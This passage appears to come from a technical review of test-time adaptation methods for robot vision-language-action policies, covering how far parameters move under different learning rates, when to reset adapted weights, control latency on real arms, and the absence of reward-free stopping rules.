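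| SALT | scales in the action expert | 0.06 | 5 steps per replan once the gate opens | until the episode ends |
| TTT-VLA | one latent prompt | 10⁻⁵ | 500 or 1,000 steps before the test | throughout the test |
| VANE | bank of latent prompts | 10⁻⁷ | one trial step after a trigger | carried forward if accepted |
| TEMPO | whole policy | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | every 128 time steps | carried forward |

SCMA is missing because Zhou and colleagues train a separate denoiser and leave the policy unchanged.

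With Adam, the learning rate roughly sets how far each parameter can move in one step. PAD's 250 updates in an episode could move a weight by up to about 0.25 if they all went in the same direction. SALT's five steps can cover the whole range of −0.15 to 0.15 that Lee and colleagues allow. These figures don't show which method changes behaviour more, because a network may respond more to a small change in a prompt than to a larger change in one weight.

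The same batch size and learning rate can have different effects on different policies. Zhang and colleagues found that updating their prompt on one observation at a time, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, sharply reduced success. When Ji and colleagues used these settings on another policy, keeping every update changed success by less than a point in all eight rows of their table.

Resetting the weights limits how far errors build up, but it discards useful corrections. PAD and SALT both lost most of their benefit when they restarted from the original weights at every update. PAD remained stable in episodes ten times the usual length, but Bodnar and colleagues found that continuing to update through many differently coloured scenes was harmful. These two findings suggest resetting whenever the scene changes, if the robot could detect the change.

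In image classification, *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that resets at fixed intervals often come too early or too late. Its method resets when the model's predictions concentrate on too few classes, and it resets more layers when the problem is more severe. A robot policy with continuous actions has no such classes. Repeated actions could serve as a warning instead, but they may also be correct, such as when an arm holds an object still.

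A softer alternative is to penalise movement away from the starting point. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) does this with a small set of added weights while the policy learns to compensate for inaccurate movements. But such a penalty can hold back good updates. When *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* penalised changes to the policy's actions, the baseline's return fell steadily from 16.8 with no penalty to 15.6 with the strongest.

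### Waiting for an update

A simulator can pause while a policy adapts, but a real robot may have to hold still mid-movement. With SmolVLA, the five gradient steps took nearly half of SALT's 559-millisecond replan, and predicting the action chunk both before and after those steps took most of the rest.

Lee and colleagues ran their real arm at 30 actions per second and executed 25 actions per chunk, so each chunk gave 0.83 seconds of movement. If updates took 559 milliseconds there too, the arm would spend about 40% of its time waiting. With the frozen policy, which takes 135 milliseconds, it would wait about 14% of the time. The longer wait may be acceptable for stacking blocks, but not for catching a ball.

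TEMPO avoids most of this delay by adapting in parallel. On the robot dog, two processor cores ran the policy, one handled the updates and one estimated the robot's motion. Parallel adaptation is much easier when the input is 49 numbers than when a billion-parameter policy has to process camera images.

VANE controls the robot with its old prompts while it tests new ones, so the robot does not have to wait for the decision. However, an accepted update takes effect only after four later comparisons, which is too late for the grasp that triggered it, but it may help with the next one.

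### No reward-free rule for stopping

None of these methods can determine from its self-supervised loss when further updates will stop helping the task. PAD keeps updating until the episode ends. ILA's performance did not improve steadily with more updates. Zhang and colleagues fix the number of steps in advance, well beyond the point where the loss levels off. This avoids choosing the best result after the fact, but it does not show that the number is a good one. VANE can reject individual updates but has no rule for ending adaptation.

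The same problem affects the learning rate. For TTT-VLA, rates ten times higher and ten times lower than 10⁻⁵ both gave lower success. A robot that cannot measure success would have no direct way to tell which rate works best.

People could score some trials and stop adapting when the adapted policy does worse than the frozen one, but detecting a small difference takes many trials. An 80% chance of detecting TTT-VLA's 3.9-point gain at the 5% significance level would require about 2,300 independent trials of each policy. For a gain as large as PAD's on the tablecloth, from 64% to 88%, about 46 trials of each would be enough.
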